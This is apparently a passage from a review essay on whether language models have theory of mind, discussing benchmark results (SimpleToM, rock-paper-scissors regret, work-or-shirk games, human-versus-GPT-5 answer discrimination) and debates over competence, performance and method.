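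The comparison with social tests is loose, however. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, only three of the 136 tasks concern implied meaning or sarcasm, and no category covers false beliefs. The researchers also chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the results exaggerate how unsteady models are on easy questions in general. But the problem also occurs on text-only tasks, where the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure.

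There is also no human score for consistency, meaning how often a person would get all sixteen answers right. People got 90.8% of the questions right, but they answered only one version of each task, once. Kelly and colleagues had also dropped the tasks that fewer than three in four people solved.

Sensitivity to wording is weak evidence that a model lacks theory of mind in particular, because the model might rely on shallow patterns for every task, including counting objects. To show a specific weakness, researchers also need to test the model on matched questions that don't involve minds. Jones and colleagues made this comparison and found that GPT-3 failed on long chains of beliefs but not on equally long chains of facts.

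### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

Cognitive scientists distinguish what someone can do (competence) from what they do on a particular occasion (performance). A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly still knows how to add. On this view, a model's best answers show what it can do, while its failures show only that something interfered with its performance.

GPT-4's perfect score on the reworded faux pas question is one of the best arguments for this view. Kelly and colleagues provide another. When models reasoned for longer, their chance of getting a task right at least once in sixteen tries hardly changed, as it was already close to 100%. But their chance of getting it right all sixteen times rose greatly, from 63.1% to 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and from 35.3% to 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This fits De Haan and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning makes models more reliable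 without giving them a new ability. However, a model could sometimes get one answer in sixteen right by luck.

This view can be used to excuse any failure, so it is testable only if it predicts when a model will succeed. For example, a model should correct its answer when given a reminder that adds nothing to what it has already worked out.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, ran a test of this kind. They used 1,147 stories of two sentences each, set in places such as shops, schools and hospitals. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

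- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

She can't see inside the can, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will therefore pay, and paying is reasonable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, including GPT-5, which the researchers added later. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

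| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

All six models almost always said that the character was unaware, but they often failed to use this when they predicted what the character would do or judged what the character did. The researchers then added the awareness question and the model's own answer to the prompt for the behaviour and judgement questions. Scores on behaviour and judgement rose to 96.9% and 84.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 82.8% and 42.2% for GPT-4o, and 89.5% and 25.8% for Llama-3.1-405B.

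General advice helped much less. GPT-4o scored 47.3% on the behaviour questions when the system prompt included an instruction to consider everyone's mental state, and 62.8% when it reasoned step by step. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that a neighbour who knew or suspected this would keep away and call animal control, without checking whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

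The reminder added no facts that the models hadn't already generated, so its effect supports the idea that they had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it. But the reminder also indicated which fact mattered. If theory of mind includes using beliefs to predict what people do, a model that needs this prompting lacks part of the ability. Hu, Sosa and Ullman contrast this with people, who think about minds unprompted and even attribute goals to simple shapes moving on a screen.

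The gap between the three scores may also be partly an effect of the test. The character is unaware in every story, so "no" is always the right answer about awareness and "reasonable" is always the right judgement. A model that tends to answer "no" would score well on the awareness question without understanding the story. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, seems more likely to have had this tendency than to have understood what people can see, since it scored 91.8% on awareness while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored only 62.1%.

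Similarly, GPT-4o scored 15.3% on judgement, far below chance, so it must usually have answered "not reasonable". It may have taken the question to be about buying mouldy crisps rather than about what Mary knew. Gu and colleagues found that people were more consistent across the three questions, so the wording can't be too unclear to follow. Adding stories in which Mary has seen the mould would show how much of the gap comes from GPT-4o giving the same answer whatever she knows.

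### Tests made for people

A test designed for children may measure something else in a model. Hu, Sosa and Ullman compare this with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on a child's forehead and shows the child a mirror. A child who touches their own forehead rather than the reflection has recognized themselves. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognizes itself or that the test is a bad one for children.

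On this view, a high score on a false-belief test may be as uninformative as the robot's, and so may a low score. A result doesn't measure a model's theory of mind if the model failed because the question was oddly worded, or passed because it had read thousands of similar stories.

Jones and colleagues agree that passing these tests doesn't show that a model has theory of mind. But they argue that writing new tests doesn't solve the problem if nobody has tried those tests on people. Psychologists designed the older tests to rule out other explanations and checked them on human participants, while new questions for models often have neither advantage. Jones and colleagues also argue that any claim about a model's theory of mind needs several kinds of evidence, probably including evidence about how the model works internally.

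Their defence is weaker than it appears, because the older tests have known faults even for people. The tests agree poorly with one another and don't consistently predict how well someone copes socially or emotionally, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. A test can still be useful for a narrower purpose. People's answers about indirect requests clearly changed with what the speaker knew, so it is informative that GPT-3's answers didn't.

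The glass-chest story showed that the demand for human scores is well founded. Hu, Sosa and Ullman also recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming that people will get everything right.

### Predicting an opponent and beating one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) have a different complaint about tests made for people. In *Position*, they argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" because they test only whether a model can predict what others will do. Psychologists need to test only the prediction because people normally use it when deciding how to act, but the researchers argue that this assumption fails for language models. They call predicting what others will do "literal" theory of mind and adapting to it "functional" theory of mind. A later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls this difference the "knowing-doing gap".

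Their main experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best response is obviously to play paper. The researchers measured how far each player fell short of this:

regret per round = (best possible total − total earned) ÷ number of rounds

A perfect player would have a regret of 0. A player that chose at random would win, draw and lose equally often, earning nothing on average, so its regret would be 1.

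The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's moves and calculated what its regret would have been had it acted on them. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that learns from the results of earlier rounds.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had used its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2-70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
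| Llama 2-70B, tuned for chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Llama 2-70B predicted almost all of its opponent's moves in rock, paper, scissors but played no better than chance. It chose each move about equally often. Game theorists recommend this strategy against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it is a poor one against an opponent that has played rock fifty times in a row.

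Including predictions in the prompt didn't close the gap. Mixtral still had a regret of 0.64 when the predictions were right 92% of the time. The newer Llama-3-70B had a regret of 0.24 even when the prompt stated the opponent's actual next move, which is worse than the simple program that learned only from experience.

However, the high prediction scores may not show much understanding. A model given "rock, rock, rock" will continue with "rock" because it has learned to continue text, which doesn't require representing the opponent as a player. Two results support this explanation: the Llama 2 models predicted better without chat tuning than with it, and Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6% when the researchers asked for the prediction as a question. The experiment is strong evidence that a good prediction score can be misleading, but weaker evidence that the models understood their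 opponent and failed to act on that understanding.

A small reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, showed the opposite pattern. Against opponents that repeated one move, its regret was only 0.07, slightly better than the simple program's, but it predicted only 63.7% of their moves. Against opponents that responded to its moves, its results depended on the game. It did very well in a cooperative game, with a regret of 0.05 compared with the program's 0.47. Its regret was 0.91 in rock-paper-scissors and 4.79 in the prisoner's dilemma, which has larger payoffs and where the program's regret was 0.25. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of theory of mind implies the other.

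### Newer models in games

Sohail and colleagues compared newer models with people in two games, using 2,099 model runs and 251 people. In the first game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. The computer-controlled employer adapts to the player, so a player who always makes the same choice does badly. Without special instructions, GPT-5 earned 26.6 points per round, which was not significantly different from what people earned.

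The other models did much worse until the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice first. With that instruction, GPT-4.1 scored as well as people, and DeepSeek's model rose from 18.0 points to 25.1. The share of rounds in which GPT-4.1 chose to work rose from about 5% to 47%, and for DeepSeek's model it rose from about 1% to 40%. People chose to work in 34% of rounds.

A researcher who tried only the plain prompt would have concluded that GPT-4.1 couldn't adapt to an opponent. Tests that use games instead of stories are therefore still sensitive to the prompt.

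The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three levels, from simple to sophisticated. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every level and was the only player that did better as its opponents became more sophisticated. DeepSeek's model did worse than people. Asking it to predict first didn't change its overall score, though its results then fell less steeply against harder opponents.

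GPT-5 outperformed people, but people had three seconds for each move and had to remember the earlier rounds, whereas the models' prompts contained the history of choices. The results still show that not all language models fail to adapt.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* tested whether models could give characters certain beliefs by moving people and objects around, and also asked the models ordinary questions about matching stories. On false beliefs, GPT-5 did about as well when acting as when answering questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower when acting. The gap that Riemer and colleagues described has therefore closed for at least one model on one task, but not for other models of the same period.

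The study also provides some of the human data on stability that *Humanity's First Exam* lacks. The researchers set the same tasks in a hotel, a hospital, a government building, a military base and a wedding reception. The setting didn't change the logic of the tasks, but it affected every model's success, including GPT-5's, more than people's. The comparison isn't exact, because the forty people could drag things around on a visual display and had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind. Even so, it supports the claim that models are less steady than people more directly than any number of model failures could without a human comparison.

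### The same answers or the same method

Hu, Sosa and Ullman think that much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. They describe theory of mind as a function, f, that starts from what someone does, A, and arrives at what that person thinks or wants, M:

f(A) = M

We can compare a model with people by checking whether it gives the same answers, or whether it reaches them by the same method. A multiplication table and a person doing long multiplication give the same answer to 12 × 12, but they use different methods, since the table only stores the answer and the person works it out.

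On this account, researchers who say that models have theory of mind have mostly shown that models' answers match people's. Those who deny it have mostly used altered stories to argue that models reach their answers by a different method than people do. Both could be right. A stronger claim about the method is that it works like a theory. The model would need some idea of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and would reason backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that best explain it.

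Hu, Sosa and Ullman want researchers to focus on how a model reaches its answers, because nobody can test every situation in which theory of mind might matter. Riemer and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that it makes no practical difference whether a model contains anything like a theory of other minds, as long as it adapts well to the people and programs it deals with.

The better choice depends on the purpose. A company about to release a chatbot for vulnerable users needs to know whether it will respond well in difficult conditions, whatever the cause of its failures. A scientist who wants to know what the model has learned needs a test with as few other difficulties as possible, because those difficulties could also cause a low score.

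### Telling GPT-5's answers from a person's

A model's answers can match people's in more than their scores. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested whether people could tell a model's explanations of the strange stories from a person's. Each judge read one story and two answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Half of the judges had to pick out the machine's answer, and the other half the person's. About 1,900 people judged GPT-4's answers, and about 1,900 others judged GPT-5's.

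The researchers used d′ to measure how well judges could tell the answers apart. A d′ of 0 means they couldn't, and higher values mean they were more accurate.

| Judges | Finding the machine's answer | Finding the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People judging GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People could still tell GPT-5's answers from human ones, but only weakly. A d′ of 0.27 means they were right roughly 55–58% of the time, and 0.77 means roughly 65–71%, depending on how d′ is converted. GPT-5 was right far more often, roughly 84–93% of the time.

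GPT-5's answers still differed from people's, but judges mostly missed the differences. A simple statistical program using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified the source 92.5% of the time for GPT-5, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4. Many judges still treated length as a clue, although GPT-5's answers, unlike GPT-4's, weren't noticeably longer than people's. The useful clues were now that GPT-5 used more punctuation and made fewer typing errors than people did.

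None of these clues has much to do with understanding the stories. Zhao and colleagues used only answers that had earned full marks, so that judges couldn't identify the machine by its mistakes. All 120 of GPT-5's answers qualified, while many of the people's did not. The study therefore shows that GPT-5's full-mark answers read much like people's, but not whether GPT-5 and people arrived at them in the same way.

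Asking the model how it reached its answer doesn't settle this either. When GPT-5 judged whether it was dealing with a person or a machine, it could name many of the features that affected its choices, but it often got their direction wrong. For instance, it said that more detail suggested a machine, although it treated detail as a sign of a person when choosing. People described their own choices more accurately. If GPT-5 can be wrong about how it made such a simple judgement, its account of how it worked out a character's belief isn't reliable evidence of its method.

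### Working out the method from the choices

Researchers can use games to study the method without relying on explanations. Sohail and colleagues wrote several strategies as equations and checked which best predicted each player's choices. A player might repeat whatever has worked, or expect the employer to keep behaving as before. A more sophisticated player also considers how their choices will influence the employer.

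The most sophisticated strategy best explained the choices of both people and GPT-5. GPT-4.1's choices fitted simple learning from rewards with the plain prompt, but fitted the sophisticated strategy when it had to predict first. The instruction to predict apparently changed how GPT-4.1 played as well as how much it earned.

GPT-5 only partly matched people. The researchers' simulations of players using the sophisticated strategy reproduced how often people switched between working and shirking. For GPT-5, they predicted switching in 43% of rounds, but it switched in 53%. In rock-paper-scissors, different equations fitted people and GPT-5 best, though this was partly because the comparison penalized complicated equations. Without the penalty, the equations that best described people fitted GPT-5 equally well.

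Such a fit is still indirect evidence. GPT-5 chose as if it were considering its influence on the employer, but other processes might produce the same choices. Experiments on internal activity give more direct evidence of how a model chooses, but they have examined smaller models and much simpler questions.

Comparing a model's method with people's also requires knowing how people work out what others are thinking, which psychologists still dispute. People may reason from a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. They may also use different methods at different times. Until psychologists know more, a finding that a model's method differs from one of these accounts won't show that it differs from what people do.

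For this reason, Hu, Sosa and Ullman favour tests that change the surface details but keep the principle the same. In one, a model learns from scenes in which a character takes a bridge across a pit because walking around it would take more effort, then has to predict what the character will do at a barrier with a hole in it. A model that has learned that people avoid unnecessary effort should predict that the character will go through the hole, while one that has learned only about bridges will have no basis for a prediction.
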